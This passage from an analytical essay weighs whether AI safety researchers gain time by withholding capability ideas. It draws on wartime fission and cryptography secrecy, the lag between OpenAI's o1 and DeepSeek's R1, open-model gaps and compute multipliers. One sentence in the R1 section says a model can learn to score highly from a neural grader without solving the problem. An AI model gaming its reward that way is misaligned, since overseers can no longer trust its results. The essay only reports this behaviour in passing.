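American censorship also left a visible gap in the journals. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through foreign journals for responses to his work. He found none, and saw that the leading Western physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

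The Soviet government restarted uranium research that autumn, but Flerov's letter may not have been the main reason. Soviet spies had obtained British plans for a bomb in 1941. Still, he had worked out from public journals that a secret programme existed.

People can also misread silence. When the US government didn't explain the design of DES, many outsiders suspected a hidden weakness that would let the NSA read their messages. Coppersmith wrote his 1994 paper partly to show that the government was hiding a strength. In January 1939, Szilard saw a telegram from one of Joliot's colleagues that mentioned secret experiments, and he guessed that Joliot was working on fission. Joliot soon was, but he hadn't started when the telegram's sender and recipient were last together in Paris, so the telegram probably referred to other experiments.

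Flerov could notice the gap in publications because many famous physicists had been writing about fission and all stopped at once. A researcher who keeps an untested idea private from the start leaves no such gap. Outsiders can infer more from a well-known group that announces a secrecy policy or stops writing about one topic.

After August 1945 everyone knew that an atomic bomb was possible. Physics Today (2012) describes how William Stephens and eight colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania used the US government's official report to work out further details of the bomb and had a book manuscript by early 1946. The report revealed far more than the fact that the bomb worked, so their speed doesn't show how much they could have done knowing only that.

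### Which case is closest to the safety community?

The cases differ in who else was looking, what kept people quiet, and what outsiders already knew:

| Secret | Wait until outsiders found it | Outsiders looking | What kept it secret | Did outsiders know it was possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | About 3 to 6½ years | A few academics | State secrecy | No |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 14 to 16 years | Very few until the late 1980s | IBM, after talks with the NSA | No |
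| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | None | One other laboratory | A voluntary promise | Many suspected it |
| A new bomb material from uranium, 1940 | Under two months | A small German programme | Voluntary censorship by physicists and editors | They knew uranium could split |
| Carbon's low absorption, 1940 | Never firmly established in wartime Germany | A small German programme | Voluntary censorship, then state secrecy | Heisenberg had predicted it |

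The long waits in cryptography are a poor guide to AI, because very few researchers outside government worked on cryptography in the 1970s. The longest-lasting secrets may also be missing from the list, as with the safety community's private ideas.

State secrecy kept GCHQ's staff from talking, but it couldn't stop outside researchers like Diffie and Hellman from finding the same ideas, and Ellis could only watch as they caught up. A state can still keep a secret for decades despite changes of staff, because it can punish people who leave and talk, which a voluntary group can't do.

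The AI safety community most resembles Szilard's group in the spring of 1939. It is small, it relies on promises of secrecy, and most of the people who could find the same ideas don't share its fears. Szilard failed to persuade one rival laboratory, even though its members were also alarmed by Hitler. Safety researchers would have to persuade many companies and universities that earn money or prestige from publishing or using such ideas.

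Breit's committee is a more hopeful example of voluntary secrecy, but safety researchers lack most of the conditions that made it work. His colleagues had come to agree on the danger, and almost every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, whereas AI researchers can post papers online without asking an editor. Safety researchers could more easily copy Breit's promise that physicists would get dated credit for work they withheld, since a researcher can store a sealed description of an idea and reveal it later.

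For more than a decade, hardly anyone outside government was looking for what the IBM team had found. A voluntary group could have the same advantage, which would let it keep an idea secret with little enforcement. But its members would have no reliable way to tell when others had started looking.

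## How fast do rivals match what AI companies keep secret?

AI companies keep methods private to protect their lead, not to slow the field, and they know that rivals are looking for those methods. But their product releases provide dates for measuring how quickly rivals catch up, which the safety community's private ideas lack. The best-documented case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 without explaining how the model was trained. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later and published its method.

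### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI had already disclosed the general approach behind o1. It said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a model earns rewards for good results. It also said that o1 did better with more of this training and more time to reason. But it left out the details, and users saw only summaries of the model's reasoning.

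DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives a recipe that others could follow. The team started with an ordinary language model and gave it problems in maths, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem. It earned a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the required format. The team then compared the reward for each answer, r, with the rewards for all 16:

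A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. If four of the 16 answers are correct, each of the four gets an A of about 1.7. If only one is correct, it gets nearly 4, so the model learns most from a rare success on a hard problem.

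The team gave this first model no examples of human reasoning. According to the revised paper, its score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its answers grew much longer. The answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For R1 itself, the team added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and several more rounds of training.

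DeepSeek also told rivals what to avoid. It had decided against using a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because a model can learn to get high scores from such a grader without solving the problem.

DeepSeek kept its training data private. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it spent only $294,000 on the reasoning training, on top of about $6 million for the model it started from. Any company that already had a good language model could afford to try similar training.

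### Was it the same method?

OpenAI hasn't published o1's training method, so outsiders can't compare it directly with DeepSeek's. The best evidence is a January 2025 statement by Mark Chen, whom OpenAI lists among the o1 project's leaders. He wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Chen had little reason to flatter a competitor, but we can't tell from "some" how much the methods differed.

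DeepSeek had also been working on parts of the method before o1 appeared. It published the formula above in early 2024, as part of a technique called group relative policy optimization. On the day DeepSeek released R1, another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5, which it had also trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning. The two companies' algorithms differed in detail, but neither used a grader for each step of the reasoning.

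Others suspected copying, including David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Within days of R1's release, he said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but he gave no details (Fortune, 2025). DeepSeek later told the referees of its paper that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the model R1 was built on had learned from web pages, some of which contained AI-written text.

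One of the referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be certain DeepSeek hadn't copied. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to replicate the work showed that the method was probably good enough without copying. This is evidence that DeepSeek could have built R1 by its published method. That matters more here than whether it did copy, because if the published method works, other developers no longer need OpenAI's.

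### How long did the secret last?

The answer depends on the starting date and what counts as a match. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 about ten weeks after o1-preview. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that the finished model beat the full version of o1 on five of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) used a different set of tests and found that R1 still trailed. On those tests, DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

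Some rivals may have been much faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a rumour that Anthropic had a working reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic did not release one until February 2025. If the rumour is true, the public release dates make Anthropic look much slower than it was.

OpenAI's lead could also have started long before it released o1. In November 2023, news reports described progress on maths problems at OpenAI in a project called Q*, which reporters later linked to o1. If OpenAI already had o1's main idea then, it had the idea to itself for at least ten months before the release and about four months afterwards. Outsiders can't tell how far the project had got by November 2023.

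The same problem affects other models. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Counting from the release date therefore leaves out the first seven months that OpenAI kept any secrets behind the model.

### Why catching up is easier than discovering

A company that wants to match a competitor's product has several kinds of help that it would not have if the competitor had told nobody about its discovery.

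Rivals gain most from an existence proof, which is evidence that an idea works. Suppose a team has ten promising ideas, only one of which works, and needs two months to test each. If it tests them in random order, it needs 11 months on average to find the right one. If it gives up after three failures, it has a 70% chance of never finding it. If a competitor's product shows which idea works, the team needs only two months and has no reason to give up early.

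AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much a demonstration can help rivals. DeepMind revealed its results in late 2020 but didn't publish the full method until July 2021. By then a small academic team that knew only the general design had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, where one runner's success made others believe they could do it too.

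The academics had the outline of the design as well as the demonstration, so the case doesn't show how much knowing that something is possible helps by itself. Either way, finding an idea that nobody has demonstrated would probably take longer than the seven months they took.

Rivals can also learn from a model's outputs. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, gaining some of that model's ability without discovering the method. Epoch AI's essay cites an experiment that used R1 as the teacher and about 800,000 examples. After this training, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

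The essay includes a guess that distillation (training on another model's outputs) lets a company reach a given level with several times less computing power. An idea that exists only in a researcher's notebook has no outputs to copy, so lags between companies again understate how long such an idea would stay hidden.

Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. OpenAI credits 21 people as foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, left four months before o1's release and founded a competing company. Another, Jason Wei, had led Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting before he joined OpenAI. There is no public evidence that anyone took o1's method to DeepSeek, but a secret that dozens of people know is likely to leak sooner than one that a single researcher knows, and a group such as Conjecture falls somewhere in between.

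Competitors can also get hints from public papers and hiring. Cloutier and colleagues point to an OpenAI paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and to the company's hiring of Noam Brown, known for his poker-playing programs. They say every major laboratory was publishing research by mid-2024 on letting models compute for longer before they answer. Such hints also shorten the lag, though they can mislead. DeepSeek, for example, succeeded without rewarding individual steps. This bias may be small for a safety researcher whose idea came from public papers, because competitors have read them too.

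All four kinds of help make the lag shorter than the wait for an idea nobody had demonstrated. But the lag also includes building time, which makes it longer than the time a rival took to find the idea. According to Epoch AI's essay, a company that learned a rival's method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a new model. If DeepSeek spent three of its four months on training and testing, it had the idea within weeks.

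### How far behind are open models?

Researchers have also measured the lag beyond R1 by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open model available. They then found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that open model, and counted the days since. These gaps averaged four months.

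"Not significantly better" is a generous test. The researchers repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated the scores. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples, so a model that was probably worse could pass. When they instead required the open model to have a higher score, the lag grew to six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, shows why the figure is imprecise. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so the leading closed models had passed its level sometime between five and eight months earlier.

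The true gap between open and closed models is probably wider, for two reasons Epoch gives. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers train more specifically for the public ones. Some companies with closed models also don't release their strongest ones.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag at four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had found gaps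 of six to ten months.

Newer figures don't show the gap continuing to shrink:

| Measurement | Published | Lag of the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, 2023 to 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, early 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
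| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

The September figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the October figure from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. The measurements use different tests, so small differences between rows mean little. Nearly all the measured lags fall between three and seven months.

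All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this is different from how long the followers will take to reach the leaders' current level. Epoch estimates that the average gap in early 2026 was eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that much progress. Open developers moving at that pace would need just as long to reach the current level, even though the measured lag is four months.

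The lag also reflects much besides secrecy, including differences in computing power. Epoch AI's essay estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as two of the main Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Some companies would trail even if they knew every method the leaders used.

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open, could grow to nine months. To limit copying, Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and companies were hiding more of their models' reasoning. But the United States had also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, so if the lag does grow, the change won't show how much of the catching up had depended on copying.

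### Was GPT-3 harder to copy?

OpenAI was much more open about GPT-3 than about o1. The GPT-3 paper, published in May 2020, described the model's design, size and main sources of training data. Even so, the first downloadable model of the same size and roughly similar ability, Meta's OPT-175B, didn't come out until May 2022, and only researchers who applied could get it.

Closed competitors matched GPT-3 more quickly. The Israeli company AI21 Labs offered a slightly larger model in August 2021, 15 months after OpenAI's paper. DeepMind dates its Gopher model, which was larger and generally better than GPT-3, to December 2020, seven months after the paper, but did not announce it until a year later. Someone watching only for publications would have thought OpenAI's lead over DeepMind lasted 19 months.

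Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the closed model that opened each later period. With GPT-3 added, the waits are:

| Closed model | Was the method public? | Wait for a comparable open model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Mostly | 24 months |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | No | 17 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | No | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | No | 4.8 months |

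Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the wait halves with each period, but three cases, each with its own set of benchmarks, are weak evidence for that. When the French company Mistral released its open model Mixtral in December 2023, it claimed to match GPT-3.5 on most standard tests. If Mixtral counts, the 17-month wait shrinks to nine months and the halving disappears. Epoch's averages don't show a halving either, since they rose from three months to four.

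Companies took longer to copy GPT-3's method, which OpenAI had mostly published, than to match later methods that it kept secret. In 2020 few companies had the chips, engineers and conviction to spend millions of dollars on a language model, but many did after ChatGPT. The number of well-funded teams that wanted such a model seems to have affected how quickly rivals caught up more than secrecy about methods did.

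### How many secrets do the companies hold?

Nobody outside the companies appears to have measured how fast rivals match their secrets. The nearest substitute is a statistical estimate of how much the secrets together contribute to progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides progress in language models into the contributions of computing power, methods that all developers share, methods private to one company, and factors specific to each model.

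Private methods matter mainly for making smaller and cheaper models perform well, where they contribute as much as shared methods do. For the most capable models, computing power matters more, and according to the study, no company is likely to stay ahead without better access to it.

Such an estimate doesn't show how many important secrets a company has. Better data or more skilled engineers could also produce results that look like the effect of a secret method. But the estimate does suggest that a private method for saving computing power would help developers below the top more than those at the top.

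### What do the lags imply for a private idea?

When a company has demonstrated an advance that others want, well-funded competitors have recently matched it within about nine months, and often within four to six. These lags give a rough upper limit on the time a safety researcher can expect to gain by showing publicly that something works while keeping the method private.

Keeping a method secret delays AI progress by much less than the time rivals take to match it. If the method speeds up progress by 1%, as assumed earlier, going without it for four months sets followers back by little more than a day. The leader loses no time because it can use the method itself, as OpenAI did when it kept o1's method private.

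Commercial lags don't limit the delay when a safety researcher tells nobody about an idea, because the leading company doesn't have it either. They also don't limit how long an undemonstrated idea stays hidden, since nobody has a product to imitate or a reason to look in the right place. Independent discovery could take years, as it did for differential cryptanalysis, or happen the following week if a company is already testing the same idea.

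A rival can also match a competitor's score without finding its secret, by using more chips, better data or another method. Two years after o1's release, outsiders still don't know exactly how OpenAI trained it. Records of companies catching up therefore show that lacking a particular secret method seldom held developers back for long, but they can't show what share of secret methods others eventually find.

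## Which ideas stay undiscovered for long, and how much does one idea matter?

Companies can often do without a rival's secret method because most methods give only a small gain. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called these gains "compute multipliers". A method with a multiplier of two lets a developer train an equally capable model with half the computing power. Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds many multipliers of about 1.2, some of about 2 and, occasionally, one of about 10.

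Steven Byrnes, who quotes the passage in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, the connections between them slow everything down, and its engineers restore the old speed. If the company counts the repair as a multiplier and the chips as extra computing power, it counts the same gain twice. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model. His doubts are about the total, though, and experiments also find that most single gains are small.

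### Do a few large ideas carry most of the gains?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without certain improvements to measure how much computing power each improvement saved. Most reduced the computing power needed by a factor of less than 1.5. Because the improvements overlapped, combining them all reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

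The big exception was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time. In these experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and about 29 times as much to reach a better one. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time computing power grows tenfold.

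Another idea that mattered more at larger scale was how to split a growing computing budget between model size and training text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on a bigger model. With 100 times the computing power, their rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the training text only 3.5 times longer. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed that both should grow equally, by about ten times each in this case. This correction, named Chinchilla after DeepMind's model, made a big difference only for large models.

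Gundlach and colleagues projected the gains up to the computing budgets of notable models in 2023. Because multipliers multiply, the shares below compare their logarithms:

| Change | Multiplier at 2023 budgets | Share of total progress |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6 | 12% |

The total multiplier is about 3,360, and two ideas account for 88% of it. This total is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had 29 million parameters. Changing the gap between the Transformer and LSTM slopes by 25% moves the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the two ideas still account for most of it. The earlier study *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that such changes in slope were negligible, but its estimate came from a mixed collection of published models,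 whereas Gundlach and colleagues compared the designs directly.

Their experiments left out better training text, which may matter as much. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han combined model designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer text gave a multiplier of 12, and the newer designs gave 3.7. Patel and Han also used small models, and they think careful selection of text may help large models less.

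Much of the progress in data comes from money and labour. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Keeping a clever way of filtering text private doesn't slow the progress that comes from experts spending hours writing examples.

Some ideas are also useless until developers have enough chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme model, in which T is computing power, A is the quality of the methods and C is the resulting capability:

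C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 100, doubling A has no effect until T grows. Keeping that improvement private causes no delay if others find it before new chips raise T.

### How many months does one idea save?

Converting a multiplier into months requires an estimate of how fast the whole field is moving. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models on a single capability scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises when developers use the same recipe with more computing power. They attributed the field's remaining improvement to better software, meaning better methods and data.

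A model's capability rises by 0.168 points each time the natural logarithm of its computing power rises by one. Better software added another 0.297 points a year. These rates imply that the computing power needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 5.9).

The range around that figure is 1 to 50, mainly because the three families give different estimates. One alone gives a yearly factor of 4, and another gives 20. Epoch AI's later best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50.

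The computing power behind notable models has also grown by about 4.1 times a year. With a software factor of six, the two together are worth about 25 times more computing power each year. An idea with multiplier g then saves 12 × ln(g) / ln(25) months. The savings for Amodei's three sizes of idea are:

| Multiplier | Software factor of 2 a year | Factor of 6 | Factor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 month | 3 weeks | 12 days |
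| 2 | 4 months | 2.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 10 | 13 months | 8.6 months | 5.2 months |

A typical successful idea therefore saves a few weeks, and a rare large one saves most of a year. If ideas overlap as much as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, each saves about a third less.

Reasoning models are a recent example of a large gain. Epoch AI estimates their early advantage at a factor of about ten on some science and maths tests, although they cost more to run. The gain came from training capable models to reason, and Epoch AI thinks such training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. The size of the gain therefore doesn't mean that chain-of-thought prompting was worth eight months in 2020.

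### What keeps others from finding an idea?

Withholding an idea buys the full amount of time only if nobody else finds it in the meantime. Many researchers may work on a problem while almost none try a particular approach. Once a field abandons an approach, few people put in the effort to find out how good it could be. For years, most researchers believed that SGD, an older training procedure, was inherently worse for Transformers than Adam, the usual choice. Gundlach and colleagues point to a 2025 study that found very little difference once SGD had the right settings. They also found hardly any research on how to scale up LSTMs, an older type of neural network.

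Large companies have a financial reason to avoid unusual ideas. Epoch AI points out that a failed gamble costs more when the training run is many times larger, so the biggest developers may stick to proven methods. Companies with fewer chips have more reason to gamble on methods that save computing power, so an unusual idea of this kind may attract a company like DeepSeek even if the biggest developers ignore it.

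An idea can also stay undiscovered because it needs knowledge that people in the field rarely have. GCHQ waited almost four years for a practical method of public-key cryptography, until it hired someone who knew enough number theory. In such cases, the number of people working on the problem is a poor guide to how many could solve it.

Other ideas take a lot of computing power to test. Peter Barnett argues in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) that restricting computing power may slow the search for better methods, because researchers must run experiments to develop and check them. A review of past advances, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest ones needed a lot of computing power to develop and validate.

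The Chinchilla correction shows how expensive experiments can delay the discovery of an idea. OpenAI's mistaken rule was public, and every developer of large models had a reason to check it, yet the error went uncorrected for about two years. Byrnes suggests that the correction made little difference until models became very large, and that finding it took many expensive training runs. A safety researcher working alone could hardly have found it first, and could not have known it was right without those runs.

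Expensive tests delay others from finding an idea, but they also stop the first finder from learning whether it works. This limits how much the expense helps someone who wants to withhold the idea. The best candidates for secrecy are ideas that others overlook only because they are unfashionable or draw on another field, since the finder may be able to test them cheaply.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that ideas that pay off only at large scale become easier to find as computing power grows, because their advantage becomes too large to miss. If nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now easily beat an LSTM. Forethought concludes that trying to hold back better methods while training runs keep growing would work less well than people had assumed. A late discovery can also have a larger immediate effect,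 since an idea with a multiplier of 3 today might have one of 100 by the time somebody finds it.

### Why does the average wait mislead?

Suppose others find nine of every ten working ideas after four months and the tenth after 60 months. The average wait is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 9.6 months, and the tenth idea accounts for six of those months. Someone who looked at a few typical cases would probably see only four-month waits and conclude that secrecy never gains more than four months.

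With this mixture, the longer an idea has stayed hidden, the longer it can be expected to remain so. If fast ideas take an average of 4 months to be found and slow ones 60, and each idea's chance of discovery is constant over time, a working idea that has stayed hidden for a year has a 65% chance of being a slow one. Its expected remaining wait is then about 40 months, much longer than at the start.

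But someone who finds an idea usually doesn't know that it works. If only one untested idea in ten works, a year in which no one else reports the idea lowers the chance that it works from 10% to about 1.4%. Small experiments don't reliably identify the failures. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researcher Alex Paino has described many changes that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale.

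### Is progress too smooth for single ideas to matter?

Some critics think even working ideas rarely make a difference on their own. In a forum exchange about Leake's argument, one commenter said that progress in deep learning (the training of large neural networks) is completely smooth because it comes from hardware and very many small innovations. On this view, even the Transformer was a small and fairly predictable step from other designs of its time, and if a simple change to the best public methods were enough for superintelligence, many people would already have thought of it.

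Another commenter replied that Leake's argument requires only that some developers have missed an idea they could have worked out from what is already known, not that the finder is the only person who has it. A finder who stays quiet avoids giving the idea to those developers, even if a rival already has it.

With a 72% share, the Transformer is hard to call a small innovation. The same data also show why progress can look smooth. A single idea whose advantage grows with computing power produces steady gains for years as developers buy more chips, so smooth progress is weak evidence that single ideas don't matter. The commenter could still be right that another team would soon have invented the Transformer.

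Measured progress has not been perfectly smooth either. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models began improving nearly twice as fast around April 2024, several months before reasoning models appeared. The evidence is weak, because their method also found an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that contained none.

Byrnes describes a related disagreement about how quickly researchers use up the available improvements. One school, which he loosely associates with Christiano, thinks that people working on a machine-learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency possible with their data and hardware, unless someone finds a fundamentally different approach. The other expects a huge number of improvements that will take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes favours the first view because he estimates that, excluding the Transformer itself, changes to the core learning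 method since 2018 have together improved efficiency less than tenfold.

Neither view gives much reason to withhold an ordinary improvement, since others will find it soon if Byrnes is right, and it is one of thousands if the other school is right. Byrnes's view does allow a case for keeping fundamentally different approaches secret, because the usual competitors may not be looking for them.

### The strongest case for withholding

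The case for withholding an idea is strongest when the idea is correct, has a large effect and is overlooked by others. For example, an idea with a multiplier of ten saves 8.6 months. If the AI level in question is 24 months away and others take five years on average to find the idea, the earlier formula for one-off gains gives an expected delay of 5.4 months from withholding it. If others take six months on average, the expected delay is only two and a half days. Withholding a typical idea, with a multiplier of 1.2, gains about two weeks even if others take five years on average to find it.

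Arguments about typical ideas don't rule out a delay of more than five months, which would matter to anyone who thinks alignment needs time. But it is hard to know which idea is worth withholding to get such a delay. Suppose one private idea in ten works, one working idea in ten has a five-year wait, and one in 20 of those has a multiplier of ten. Then only one private idea in 2,000 meets all three conditions, and the chance of picking one adds about two hours to the expected delay from withholding an idea chosen at random. If a researcher could pick ideas well enough that one in 20 met the conditions, the figure would rise to about eight days per idea.

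The history of machine learning gives little reason to expect researchers to judge well which ideas will matter. Critics of secrecy point out that several standard techniques, including batch normalisation, worked for reasons that arguably differed from the ones their inventors gave. A lot of clever work on Bayesian neural networks, which estimate their own uncertainty, led to very little. A safety researcher who doesn't follow the latest capabilities work may also overestimate how new an idea is.

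Still, some large ideas can be recognised early. The Transformer had a multiplier of about eight even in tiny models, far above the usual 1.2 or 1.5. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips, and a researcher with a similar budget could train a new design at several sizes to see whether its advantage grows. But such a test would be capabilities research, and it would miss ideas like the Chinchilla correction, which barely shows up in small models.

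The best argument for secrecy may come from Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to replace language models. He thinks it will need very little computing power to reach human-level ability if someone builds it efficiently. Its key ideas would then be enormously important and take little computing power to test, and most of the field might be working on other approaches. This is a prediction, and MIRI's search for deep insights of that kind produced none that outsiders know of. But a researcher who shares Byrnes's view has a much better reason to keep an idea private than one who has found a slightly faster way to train a Transformer.

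### Will AI researchers shorten the wait?

AI systems that do research could shorten the time ideas stay undiscovered by adding more searchers. Patel and Han report a remark by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that many past improvements in training text look like the kind automated researchers could find by experiment. Such systems could train small models on different selections of text and keep whatever works best. Finding these improvements depends more on repeated testing than on originality, so keeping them private would gain little time once machines can do the testing.

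There is more public evidence about AI's help with programming than about its help with new ideas. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research, includes a July 2026 analysis of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added very-high-effort code rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. Epoch AI sees signs that AI contributed to this rise. Faster programming makes experiments quicker to set up, but it doesn't show that AI systems can work out which experiments are worth running.

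A report on the same list argues that the difficulty of dividing work and combining the results may slow even millions of automated researchers. This should matter less for rediscovery than for large projects, since thousands of systems can test separate small ideas with little coordination.

Computing power is likely to be a bigger obstacle. In one rough model from a forum discussion, research speed is proportional to the square root of research labour times computing power. If AI systems provide ten times the labour and the number of chips stays the same, research goes about 3.2 times faster. If waits shorten in proportion, a five-year wait falls to 19 months. With powerful AI still 24 months away, the expected delay from withholding the idea with a multiplier of ten then drops from 5.4 months to about two.

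Automated researchers will probably shorten the wait for some ideas more than for others. They will still need chips to test ideas that work only at large scale, so those waits may not shrink much. The wait should shrink most for ideas that take little compute to test, which are also the ones a lone safety researcher is most likely to recognise. Because language models are trained on text from many fields, they may also find connections that specialists miss, although training on published work could give them the same habits as the people who wrote it.

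How soon others find an idea also depends on where it came from. Many people use the same few AI models, so a researcher who got an idea while talking to one of them should expect others to find it soon. Someone else may already have asked the model a similar question and received much the same answer.

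## What does secrecy cost safety research?

Delaying AI by a few days helps only if safety researchers do useful work in those days, and secrecy slows their work too. Most of the evidence for this slowdown comes from people describing their own experience, which shows how secrecy harms safety research but not how much.

### Mistakes that nobody points out

An idea kept private gets no criticism. *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (Beren, 2023) describes the failures that tend to follow. Beren, who worked at Conjecture, initially favoured secrecy but changed his mind after seeing how it worked in practice.

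People often told him they had an idea that might substantially advance capabilities. When they later shared it with him, he found that other researchers had published the same idea years before, with very mixed results. The people guarding these ideas had rarely done a proper literature search. That made some sense, because a search is tedious and seems to have little point once you've decided not to use the idea. But because they never learned that their ideas were old or didn't work, they kept believing that dangerous ideas were easy to come up with.

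A literature search can miss failures, since researchers rarely publish them. Beren suspects that many apparent gaps in the literature are ideas that PhD students tried, failed at and moved on from. Someone who talked openly about such an idea might meet one of those students and learn that it had been tried.

Secrecy also rewards exaggeration. A researcher who claims to have a dangerous idea seems both clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. Beren compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced stock.

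He could judge only the ideas that people eventually showed him, though. Anyone guarding a really new one may never have told him.

### A confidential project at MIRI

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a project that Kwa joined in September 2022. Nate Soares advised the small team for about four hours a day, one week in every six. The team first studied the "sharp left turn", the worry that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations but its good behaviour won't. It later looked for basic insights into how an idealised goal-seeking mind would think.

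As Kwa understood the rules, team members could share their own ideas but needed Soares's approval to share his. The project's purpose was to learn Soares's way of thinking, so they could hardly tell which ideas were their own. Before sharing anything, they would have had to work out which insights it drew on and where those insights came from. This discouraged them from sharing at all.

Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team, because he thought the models were close to capability insights. He saw some benefit in sharing them, but thought the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk.

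Around the end of Kwa's year, the team talked to an alignment researcher outside the project. The researcher pointed out so many problems that Kwa says he would have left if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists to lead to many easy discoveries.

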